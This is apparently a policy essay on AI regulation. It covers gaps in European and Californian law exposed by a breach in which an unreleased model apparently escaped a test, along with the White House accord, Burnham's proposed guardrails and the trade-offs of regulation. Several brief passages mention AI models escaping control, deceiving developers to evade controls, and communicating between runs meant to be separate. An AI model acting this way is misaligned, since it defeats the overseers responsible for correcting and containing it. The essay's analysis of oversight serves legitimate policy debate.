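The Hugging Face breach exposes a weakness in both the European and the Californian law. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it barely covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test. California's law does cover the risks of a company's internal use, but most of its reporting categories require a death or an injury, and nobody has reported either from the breach. One category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the breach qualifies.

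Europe has also changed its compensation law. From 9 December 2026, its new product liability rules treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim without proving that the developer was careless. The rules would not help a company in Hugging Face's position because they compensate only individuals.

In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. An auditor could find a real problem, but the company would decide what to do about it. Companies can also delay development without an accord. WSOC-TV carried an Associated Press report on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. That is useful, but Anthropic chose both the delay and its length.

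### The Manchester compact

The same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries should agree on four guardrails. 10 Downing Street sets them out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
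- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third are nearly design criteria. Negotiators would still have to define an incident, set how many hours "quickly" means, and decide who chooses the experts. The first is a goal that nobody yet knows how to guarantee for the most capable systems, though a rule could require a tested way to shut one down. The fourth is too vague to check. None of the four makes companies pay for harm, protects whistleblowers, or lets a government stop a release over the developer's objection, all of which the parliamentary committee wanted.

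Burnham based his warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the letter's conclusion that AI abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute added that it remained highly uncertain. Burnham also disclosed that attackers had apparently used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. That attack is evidence of misuse, but it does not show that people are losing control of AI.

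Britain hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit it will host on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The AI Security Institute will first publish proposed international standards for discussion. The parliamentary committee supports an international agreement but wants Britain to pass its own law without waiting for one. In September the AI minister wrote to the committee's chair, without committing to any intervention, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

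To know what is happening inside a company's training run, a government needs access, incident reports and staff who can interpret them, even if it is led by a decisive president. President Trump sees no need for international guardrails. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. There is a serious case for relying on an elected leader, who can act faster than a summit and answers to voters. But that leader still depends on this information, and the American government's centre for testing AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

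### Cost, delay, rivalry and old rules

Independent tests are expensive, and TechRadar points out that requiring them could strengthen rich companies such as OpenAI. Applying the heaviest duties only to the most capable systems would reduce this effect. Continual updates are harder to deal with. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) note in *AI & Human Rights* that developers keep changing their systems after release, so a company that updates its model every week could need 52 assessments a year. The Commons committee would require a new assessment only after a material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use. That would work if the regulator defined "material" in advance, for example as a set rise in the score on an agreed test.

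Ludlam and colleagues observe that an AI Act would take time to draft and bring in, so it could not deal with immediate risks. This is a reason to start with duties that need little preparation, such as incident reports and whistleblower protection, and to use powers the government already has. The government could refuse to buy AI systems from developers that deny the institute access, much as NIH enforced its rules through funding. New laws can also delay useful products. A few weeks of checks may hold up a system that would help doctors, and a regulator should count that loss, though it is limited if the law sets a deadline for the regulator's decision.

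Rivalry between states is a more serious objection, because a country that stops its own companies may only hand the lead to others. This is a strong argument against a long halt to training in one country, but a much weaker one against access, verification and reporting, which take developers little time. Rivals also have some interest in each other's safety, because agents that escape in one country can attack computers in another, and no country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that a September declaration led by Finland and Norway called for an independent supervisory body, though such a body could do little about the largest developers without American and Chinese support.

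Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, as the warning label on saccharin did. A single regulator for every sector might make this worse by applying one rule to hospitals and law firms alike. An expiry date helps, but it can end a rule that is still needed. A safety case gives the regulator a better basis for review, because it records the assumptions behind each requirement. If later tests show that a feared ability does not help attackers, the regulator can drop the safeguard against it. If agents turn out to communicate between runs that were thought to be separate, the regulator can look up which approvals assumed this separation and suspend them the same day.
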